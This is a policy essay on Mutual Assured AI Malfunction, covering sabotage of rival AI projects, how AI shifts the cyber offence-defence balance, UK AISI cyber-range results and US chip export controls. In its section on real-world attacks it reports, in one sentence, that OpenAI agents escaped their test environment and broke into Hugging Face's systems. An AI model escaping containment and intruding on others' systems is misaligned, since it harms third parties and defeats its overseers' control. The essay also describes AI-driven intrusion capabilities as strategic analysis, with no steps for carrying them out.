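# Offence-defence asymmetry in AI-enabled cyber and infrastructure sabotage between rival states

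## What it means to hold a rival's AI project at risk

In deterrence theory, a state holds something at risk when it can damage that thing whenever it chooses and the owner knows it. During the Cold War, states mostly held cities and missile forces at risk. Some strategists now want to do the same with AI projects. An AI project here means everything a state or its companies use to build the most capable AI systems: data centres, chips, power supply, staff, software and the trained models. These strategists argue that if the United States and China could each wreck the other's project, neither would dare to use AI to seek dominance.

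The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age, in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. The comparison is loose, and much depends on questions that did not arise with nuclear weapons, starting with which parts of an AI project a rival could sabotage.

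### The parts of an AI project

Developers train a leading model by running one enormous calculation across many thousands of specialised chips, wired together to work as a single machine. The chips sit in data centres. *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permit records, describes warehouses that draw as much power as small cities. Builders take the largest of them from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction but a long time for an owner to wait for a replacement.

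In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that servers, including their chips, make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Networking equipment, the building, substations, electricity and water make up the rest. Cheaper components can still be essential. Liquid cooling adds only 7–10% to construction costs in Epoch AI's cost model, but servers overheat without cooling. The chillers are also so big that Epoch AI can find large sites by looking for them in satellite images, and a rival's intelligence service can presumably do the same.

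The largest AI sites are growing, but Epoch AI's figures give no reason to think that a single site holds a growing share of the computing a leading developer uses. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months since August 2024. These rates are about 2.3 and 3.3 times a year, so the loss of the largest site would deprive its owner of more computing each year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's total compute at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. That total has tripled each year, faster than the power of the record site. The comparison is limited because the two series cover different periods and OpenAI is only one company.

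OpenAI rents computing capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a saboteur would face several companies, each with its own equipment and guards. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A government with emergency powers could give some of the chips used for other purposes to a developer that had lost its own.

Software and model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are stored as files. A thief can copy them, but destroying one copy achieves little if the developer has kept others. David Abecassis makes a similar point about corrupted training runs in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI. Engineers who notice the damage, he writes, can go back to an earlier saved version. Staff have no such backup,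 and much of what they know about making a training run work may not be written down.

### Denial and punishment

In his *Introduction* to a 2021 volume on deterrence, Lawrence Freedman describes the basic idea as one party persuading another that it will lose more than it gains by taking a step. He traces the idea to criminology, and to Jeremy Bentham's assumption that criminals are rational enough to weigh punishment against profit.

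Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. A heavy bicycle lock deters thieves by denial, because it makes the theft likely to fail. Jailing bicycle thieves deters by punishment, because a thief who expects to be jailed has reason not to steal even if he could get the bicycle. NATO relied on both in Cold War Europe. Its conventional forces provided denial to the extent that they could stop a Soviet invasion. Its threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons was deterrence by punishment, but there was doubt about whether the United States would carry it out, because doing so would expose American cities to a Soviet reply.

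In the same volume, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable than punishment. An aggressor can convince itself that the other side will not punish it, but troops standing in its path leave little room for doubt.

MAIM is essentially a form of denial, because the threat is that the AI project itself will fail. But the cyclist's lock and NATO's tanks are defences that their owners keep on their own or an ally's ground and can display, whereas a state that wants to deny its rival an AI breakthrough has to break things inside the rival's territory or networks. Advocates of MAIM therefore cannot assume that it will deter as well as other forms of denial have. The target can repair and harden itself, and a saboteur who reveals the means of attack in advance may lose them.

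### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that a large lead in AI may threaten the survival of everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the case and answer the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could produce new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even get around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. They have a motive to stop the project in either case.

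American and Chinese AI systems are perhaps months apart, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one, could make a lead of months unbridgeable. This is the most speculative step in the argument. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also gives a good reason to doubt that such a lead would let one state disarm a nuclear rival. A nuclear state can keep its command systems off any network, and even a very clever attempt to disable its arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Still, the premise requires only that governments fear such a lead, and they may come to fear it whether or not it is possible.

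Hendrycks and Khoja describe AI projects as vulnerable in three ways. Hardware worth billions of dollars sits in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is what they call remarkably lax, and chip supply chains are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race. This account seems right about AI projects in general, but it does not show how exposed the American project is to China, or the Chinese project to the United States.

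The authors infer the third premise, that rivals will threaten sabotage and carry it out if necessary, from motive and means. No assurance of peaceful intent would satisfy a government that believed its existence was at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. A state that expects sabotage holds back, and if all the leading states expect it, the result is MAIM.

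*Superintelligence Strategy* defends two conclusions, which Delaney separates. It predicts that states will end up in this condition by default, and it recommends that they maintain it with agreed red lines, inspections and clear warnings, because the alternatives are worse. A reader can accept either conclusion without the other.

Delaney also estimates how likely the prediction is to hold if the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if America alone got superintelligence. If so, he gives about a 60% chance that China would mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then another 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. Delaney presents these figures as guesses, but they show that three fairly plausible steps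 can be unlikely in combination. The third step, in which the victim gives way, is easy to overlook in the original argument.

### The escalation ladder

A state would probably not begin with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible interventions as an escalation ladder, which strategists adopted in the 1960s to think about how a war might widen in stages.

Espionage is the lowest step on the escalation ladder. It damages nothing, but a state needs it to know how far its rival has got. Covert sabotage comes next. It makes a training run fail or produce a worse model, and the developer may not learn why. Overt cyberattacks are the third step, and the victim can tell that someone is sending a message. Physical strikes on data centres and the power plants that supply them are the fourth. The highest step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's version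 extends to killing leading researchers, and then to nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one below it.

MIRI's essay gives two reasons for escalating in steps. The rival gets repeated chances to back down, and the saboteur, who cannot be sure what will work, finds out whether mild measures are enough. The essay also points out that the most extreme steps, such as attacking the rival's ports or power grid because of an AI project, rely on the threat of punishment rather than on denial, which raises doubts about the attacker's resolve.

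There is also a tension on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, where the covert options are the easiest to use but the worst at deterring. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, reasonably, that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a government that expects sabotage has reason for caution whoever is responsible. But a developer who mistakes covert sabotage for an ordinary bug learns nothing about anyone's red lines.

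### Seven conditions for deterrence

Drawing on Mazarr's work, Abecassis sets out seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet. In paraphrase:

1. The rival cannot get what it wants without crossing a red line.
2. The deterring state can detect the crossing.
3. It can explain to the rival where the line runs.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat (credible capability).
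5. The rival believes that it would do so, despite the cost to itself (credible will).
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival stands to gain (sufficient cost).
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits at all.

Abecassis thinks MAIM as proposed fails several of these. The red lines have been criticised most. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts them with a nuclear attack, which unmistakably crosses a line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals could see each other's progress well enough to enforce any red line.

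The differences between the United States and China matter most for credible capability, credible will and sufficient threatened harm. Even if both countries agreed on a perfect red line and monitored it perfectly, only one of them might have the means to enforce it.

Sufficient cost is the least obvious of these. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops under threat or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it has no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its defiance would reveal its intentions and justify harsher measures. The reply helps, but it relies on the higher rungs of the ladder, because if sabotage of the project alone cannot deter a state, only the threat of something worse can.

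### What "mutual" requires

States have sabotaged rivals' strategic projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In none of these cases could the victim do the same to the attacker's own weapons programme, so they give little guidance on mutual sabotage.

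Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, write that stability would require *each* side to have enough visibility into the other's project, enough ability to disrupt it, and the ability to act before the rival could secretly break out. MAIM contains two threats, an American one against China's project and a Chinese one against America's, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Delaney's 25% concerns only the Chinese threat. If only one threat is real, the state that can make it can block its rival's AI project without facing the same threat itself.

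Whether a state can hold a rival's AI project at risk depends on several variables, including dependence, intrusion and delay, and each can differ between states. Dependence is how far the project relies on goods that the opposing state makes or can block. Intrusion is how deeply that state has already penetrated the networks and infrastructure the project runs on. Either can supply the capability to do harm, so a state weak in one may make up for it with the other. Delay is how long the harm would set the project back. Greater access can't make up for a delay too short to matter. For example, a developer that is a year ahead is still ahead after losing a month.

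The last variable is fear of retaliation, which affects a state's will to attack. Delaney expects Beijing to feel this fear most when considering physical strikes on American soil, especially if Washington had publicly promised to respond to them. He adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economic and military power that the victim may see an attack on it as a larger act than the attacker intended.

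## The offence-defence balance in cyberspace and how AI moves it

Covert sabotage and open cyberattacks come before missiles on the escalation ladder, so MAIM depends heavily on how often such attacks would work. That depends partly on what international relations scholars call the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending, given the technology available to everyone. It also depends on differences between the two states, and people often confuse these two factors.

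### What the balance measures

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, made the idea of an offence-defence balance famous in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He argued that when attack is easier than defence, even states that want only security have reason to arm heavily and strike first, but that when defence is easier, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

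In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender spends $1 billion and the attacker must spend $3 billion to win, the ratio is three and defence has the advantage. Land warfare has had roughly this ratio, according to the old rule of thumb that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender.

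Many officials and scholars believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, because an attacker seems to need only one way in while the defender has to close them all. Rebecca Slayton objected to such sweeping claims in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). Glaser and Kaufmann assumed that both sides use their forces about as well as they can. Slayton thinks skill matters too much in cyberspace to make that assumption, because the cost of an operation depends mainly on how well an organisation builds and manages complicated software. In her view, attackers have done well largely because defenders run their systems badly and attackers' goals are often simple.

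Precise physical damage is harder to achieve. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, very likely cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. The estimate is necessarily rough, but Stuxnet resembles sabotage of an AI project more closely than the theft of a personnel database does.

The word "balance" also has at least five meanings, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025). It can mean how likely states are to attack one another, how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, how much influence a state gains by threatening to attack, or how much inconvenience people accept to stay safe. These can move in different directions. A small country might gain influence over a large one by threatening its many digital targets, even as attacks became rarer. Spending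 is a poor guide to the balance because estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of up to a million.

Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours offence and nine that it favours defence. Some of the opposing arguments describe the same situation. For example, attackers need only one success, but they have to penetrate every layer of defence to get it. He concluded that an overall judgement of which side has the advantage was probably not feasible, and would not be very useful anyway, because the goal is to shift the balance towards defence wherever it now stands.

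That last reason works for a government trying to protect its networks, but not for MAIM, which relies on attacks succeeding. If AI made data centres and power stations nearly impossible to break into, most people would be safer from hackers, but a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project through its networks would be empty. Assessing MAIM therefore does require knowing which way the balance falls, at least for this kind of target.

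MAIM also removes some of the attacker's advantages that Lohn lists. Attackers can usually choose whom to strike, and a criminal who finds one hospital well protected can try the next. A state that wants to stop a particular AI project has only a few targets that matter. Attackers can usually also choose when to strike, but this state has to act before its rival's breakthrough, whether or not the operation is ready.

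### Balance and asymmetry

An offence-defence asymmetry is a difference between two particular states in how well each can attack the other and withstand the other's attacks. For example, there is an asymmetry between rival states A and B if A is more likely to succeed in sabotaging B's AI project than B is in sabotaging A's.

| A's chance of success against B | B's chance of success against A | Balance | Relation between the two states |
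|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Favours offence | Symmetric |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Favours defence | Symmetric |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | No single verdict | Asymmetric, in A's favour |

MAIM needs something like the 0.8/0.8 case. At 0.2/0.2, neither state has much to fear, so the race continues. At 0.8/0.2, A can probably stop B's project while its own is fairly safe. Those two figures average 0.5, so someone who looked only at the offence-defence balance would see an even contest.

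A technology that everyone can use tends to make attack easier, or harder, for both rivals. Differences in their skill, existing network access, quality of defences and access to the technology itself give one side an advantage. A report that a new model can break into company networks is therefore evidence that attack has become easier in general, but weak evidence about whether Washington or Beijing gains more.

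Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that cyberattacks in past conflicts helped on the battlefield only where the attacker far outclassed its target. Their examples include Russia against Georgia in 2008, the United States against the Islamic State in 2016, and the recent American operation in Venezuela, when Caracas briefly lost power as US forces went in. Even in these cases, cyberattacks only supported the main effort. Russia and Ukraine were a closer match in 2022, and Russian cyberattacks on communications and energy did limited damage, from which Ukraine recovered quickly.

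Bahrami and colleagues blame the limits of human operators for this disappointing record. They draw on Lennart Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma", in which an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control usually loses some of the other two. A team that hurries, for instance, has less time to learn how the target works and is more likely to cause the wrong effect. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to ease these limits by letting attackers hit many targets at once and rebuild their tools faster than defenders adapt. An attacker who does damage faster than the victim can repair it could make even reversible damage last. Several of the paper's authors work for AI security companies, which is a reason for some caution, but the mechanism is plausible.

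### What AI changes for each side

Many sophisticated attacks start from a software flaw that the defender has not fixed, and AI has become good at finding such flaws. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that the security company XBow had topped a bug-hunting leaderboard the year before, ahead of every human. Lohn also said that Anthropic and other AI companies had a backlog of thousands of new flaws.

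After breaking into a network, an attacker has to work out how it is organised, gain more privileges and move from one machine to the next, which can take skilled people days or weeks. AI agents can now do much of this themselves, and an attacker can run many at once. Defenders usually protect networks with several imperfect layers and expect an intruder to fail at one of them. Lohn thinks the scale of AI attacks is a problem for this approach, because an AI that keeps probing learns where the holes are.

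Defenders can use the same abilities. AI can review code before a company releases it, write patches for flaws in older software, and help administrators fix default passwords and other basic mistakes, which Lohn says were behind most major intrusions. It can also monitor far more network activity than human analysts have time to. Defenders also have the advantage of being able to inspect their own systems openly and change how they are built.

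A patch protects no one until people install it. Operators hesitate to do so because some machines are hard to shut down or restart, and patches occasionally crash the computers they are supposed to protect. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack those who are slow to update. AI shortens the time they need. Lohn warns that an American lead in finding flaws, and even in fixing them, could therefore give rivals a large supply of intrusion tools. Some software maintainers have already closed their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because they could not keep up with the reports.

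In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, offence gains at low levels of investment and defence gains at high ones. This is a reason to expect the balance to change direction over time. If neither side searches much, they seldom find the same flaws, so whatever the attacker finds is probably still unpatched. If both search very thoroughly, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds.

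A calculation much cruder than their model shows how this works. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker needs just one that the defender has not fixed. Each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. Any one flaw is then useful to the attacker with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that at least one of the ten is useful is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the defender installs only half of its fixes in time.

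| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance if the defender installs every fix | Attacker's chance if the defender installs half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 99.9% |

If the defender patches quickly, the attacker does very well at first and then badly. If the defender patches slowly, the attacker keeps doing well, and more searching by both sides only helps the attacker. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that a defender's patching speed can matter more than its AI's skill at finding flaws.

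Industrial equipment tends to be slow to patch. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that critical sectors such as energy still rely on old systems not designed to go online, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. An executive at the security company Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems can be difficult to patch or unable to run modern security controls. A power station may have to wait for planned maintenance to install a patch, whereas a web company can update its servers several times a day. Defenders of industrial equipment therefore gain the least from AI that finds and fixes flaws, while attackers gain as much as they do elsewhere.

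This is a problem for the owners of AI projects, which depend on power and cooling equipment as well as software. An AI developer can patch its own code quickly, but not a utility's substation. There are other ways to protect this equipment, such as keeping it off the internet. And as Slayton points out, finding a flaw still doesn't give an attacker the knowledge of a particular plant needed to cause controlled physical damage.

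### How well AI attacks simulated networks

The most detailed public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests AI models before their release. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

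In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is closer than an office network to the equipment that keeps a data centre running.

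AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI records or estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

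Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI could not tell how far above, because the models solved nearly all of its tasks. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text it could process.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much stronger security and no route that its designers had deliberately left open. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

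Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models an objective but no advice on how to reach it. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

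Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several problems with the result. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models helping with attacks. On the other hand, AISI thinks better tools or a larger budget could have improved the results, and it did not test how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, which is probably how a state would use them.

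### What the simulations leave out

Neither simulated network had security staff to detect and remove intruders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but The Last Ones had no active defence at all, and models there weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI's results therefore can't show whether the models could get past a competent security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, made the same point. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help, given the security he usually sees.

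The absence of defenders from cyber range tests matters even more for sabotage than for theft. A thief can leave once the data is out, but a state that wants to hold a rival's AI project at risk has to stay hidden for months or years and still have working access when it decides to act. A range test that ends in success after 15 hours does not measure whether an attacker can do this. It also does not measure damage, since an attacker can take control of a network without stopping the work that depends on it.

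Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes another reason for doubt. Sceptics of Mythos Preview argue that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about states, which may keep access in reserve and would have no reason to cause a catastrophe as soon as a better tool appeared.

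In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. By the company's own estimate, AI did 80–90% of the work and people intervened at a few important decisions. Lohn says the attackers linked about twenty AI models with different jobs and used only familiar tools and techniques. AI let them try a great many approaches. The attacks are evidence that AI lets attackers work at scale with much less human labour per target, but not that it gives them a new ability to break into well-defended systems.

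The attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 look similar. It had recorded several incidents since September in which attackers used autonomous hacking tools, some of which disrupted the victims. The attackers exploited weak passwords and similar lapses rather than new flaws, and the tools mainly made them faster, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of this large rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

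In at least one case, AI has found new flaws and used them against a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the incident as proof that AI can carry out a complete attack in the real world. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country that August. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants Washington to invest in such tools, so its broader conclusions warrant some caution. But the Hugging Face break-in did happen, which makes it hard to dismiss the range results as artefacts of simulation.

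### American and Chinese models

The strongest models in these tests are all American. In July 2026 AISI compared them with two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the two Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

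The size of the gap depends on the task. On short tasks that test one skill at a time, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was not among the best when it came out. AISI can't tell whether the two models lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. But a long run on the range cost about $85 with Anthropic's comparable models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who needs many attempts may prefer the cheaper model, provided it can do the job.

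Tests later in July showed why that proviso matters. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the best American models by the time of the tests, so the gap was larger than the dates of the first completions suggest.

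The difference was larger when the testers gave the models known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target's machine. The best American models built such attacks for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 built none. In this test, a lag of a few months meant being unable to build the most valuable kind of attack, rather than being slightly worse at everything.

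How much of this advantage the United States keeps depends on who can use the models. Open-weight models are available to both states, so they shift the balance without creating much asymmetry. Restricted release creates more. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to chosen organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Lohn supports this kind of early access but points out that it gives China a motive to steal Mythos, since theft would be the only way to learn what it can do.

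In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) doubts that the restriction still achieves much. He wrote in June, just after cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned organisations to prepare. The Kimi K3 results a month later suggest that he declared the matter settled too soon. He may still be right in the longer run, because the NCSC expects open models to reach the level of GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

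None of these tests compares the two governments. State agencies may have models and tools that they don't release, and they have experienced human hackers who can make up for a weaker model. Chinese attackers can also use American models, as the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 showed. The US government's CAISI has tested the strongest American models with their safeguards off, but whether US intelligence agencies can use them that way is not public.

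### Whether a lead of months matters

If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, models with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This is a useful advantage, and it may be larger because the newest American models have beaten the trend. But it is far smaller than the overmatch behind the successful wartime attacks that Bahrami and colleagues describe.

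Intrusions can last for years. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years when US agencies exposed it. An intruder who got in with old methods does not lose access when the other side acquires a better model. Patching the original flaw may not remove the intruder, who may have stolen passwords by then and can log in like an employee. Against intruders who are already inside, the American lead matters only if defenders use it to find and remove them.

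A lead in AI matters more for new access, because the state with the better model can get into systems that its rival can't yet enter. It may keep that access long after the rival's models catch up, so a temporary lead could turn into a lasting asymmetry in access. But defenders replace machines, change passwords and sometimes find intruders, so the state has to maintain its access and may have to regain it.

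Defenders face a similar deadline. The NCSC now tells organisations to patch within hours rather than days. A well-run software company can fix a great deal in four to seven months, but a utility can't replace its old control equipment in that time. So the American lead probably protects AI developers' own software more than the power supply their data centres depend on, and a rival would presumably take this into account when choosing where to attack.

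## Cutting off chips, power equipment and spare parts

A state can also slow a rival's AI project by refusing to sell goods the project needs. Supply leverage is the power to stop or delay goods that a rival cannot soon get elsewhere. The United States and its allies have it through AI chips and the machines that make them. China has it through refined minerals, most large batteries and some of the heavy electrical equipment that data centres need. The US and Chinese governments have both used this leverage, so there is better evidence about how these threats work than about sabotage of AI projects.

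### What an embargo takes away

An embargo stops deliveries but doesn't switch off equipment already running. Suppose a country that imports all of its equipment has 100 units of compute today and plans to have 300 in a year. A total embargo would block the 200 units not yet delivered, which are two thirds of the compute planned for next year, but none of the compute in use now would be lost. Tripling in a year is realistic, since OpenAI's total compute has roughly tripled each year since 2023.

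More generally, if a country plans to multiply its compute by *g* over a year, the embargo reduces the planned year-end total by a fraction 1 − 1/*g*. If the country has stockpiled enough equipment for six months of steady growth, it reaches √*g* times its starting compute before it has to stop, and the loss falls to 1 − 1/√*g*.

| Planned growth over the year | Planned compute lost with no stockpile | Planned compute lost with six months' stockpile |
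|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 17% | 9% |
| 2 times | 50% | 29% |
| 3 times | 67% | 42% |

The faster a project is growing, the more an embargo hurts it. But an embargo does little to a developer that can reach a breakthrough with the compute it already has. To prevent the breakthrough, the embargo has to begin well in advance, probably before the rival has crossed any red line.

An embargo also takes longer to affect a country's compute the further up the supply chain it falls. Cutting off chips immediately stops compute from growing, unless the country can make its own. Cutting off chipmaking machines leaves existing factories running, so the country still adds about the same number of chips each year, but that number stops rising. Cutting off the metals that go into those machines would take even longer to affect anyone's compute.

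### Chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it still bans sales of Nvidia's two most recent generations, Blackwell and Rubin. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the older H200, under conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). One condition is that Nvidia could ship at most half as many chips to China as it sold to American customers for use in the United States.

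Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason.

Beijing was also keeping chips out. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter mainland China, because the Chinese government wants its technology companies to use domestic processors. China is apparently willing to have less compute now so that it depends less on America later. An American threat to withhold H200s is therefore weaker than the sales figures alone would suggest.

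Chinese companies have also obtained chips that Washington never approved. Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Neither the testimony nor the study shows how many of these chips Chinese companies obtained, and Washington can't recall them.

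The United States has more power over chips that Chinese companies rent. For several years these companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A US rule of 16 November 2026 aims to end this by requiring suppliers to get a licence before they provide chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of processing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

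An embargo affects only future deliveries, except in the case of rented compute. Chinese developers could lose access to machines they are using today if the United States can identify the customers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, responded that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

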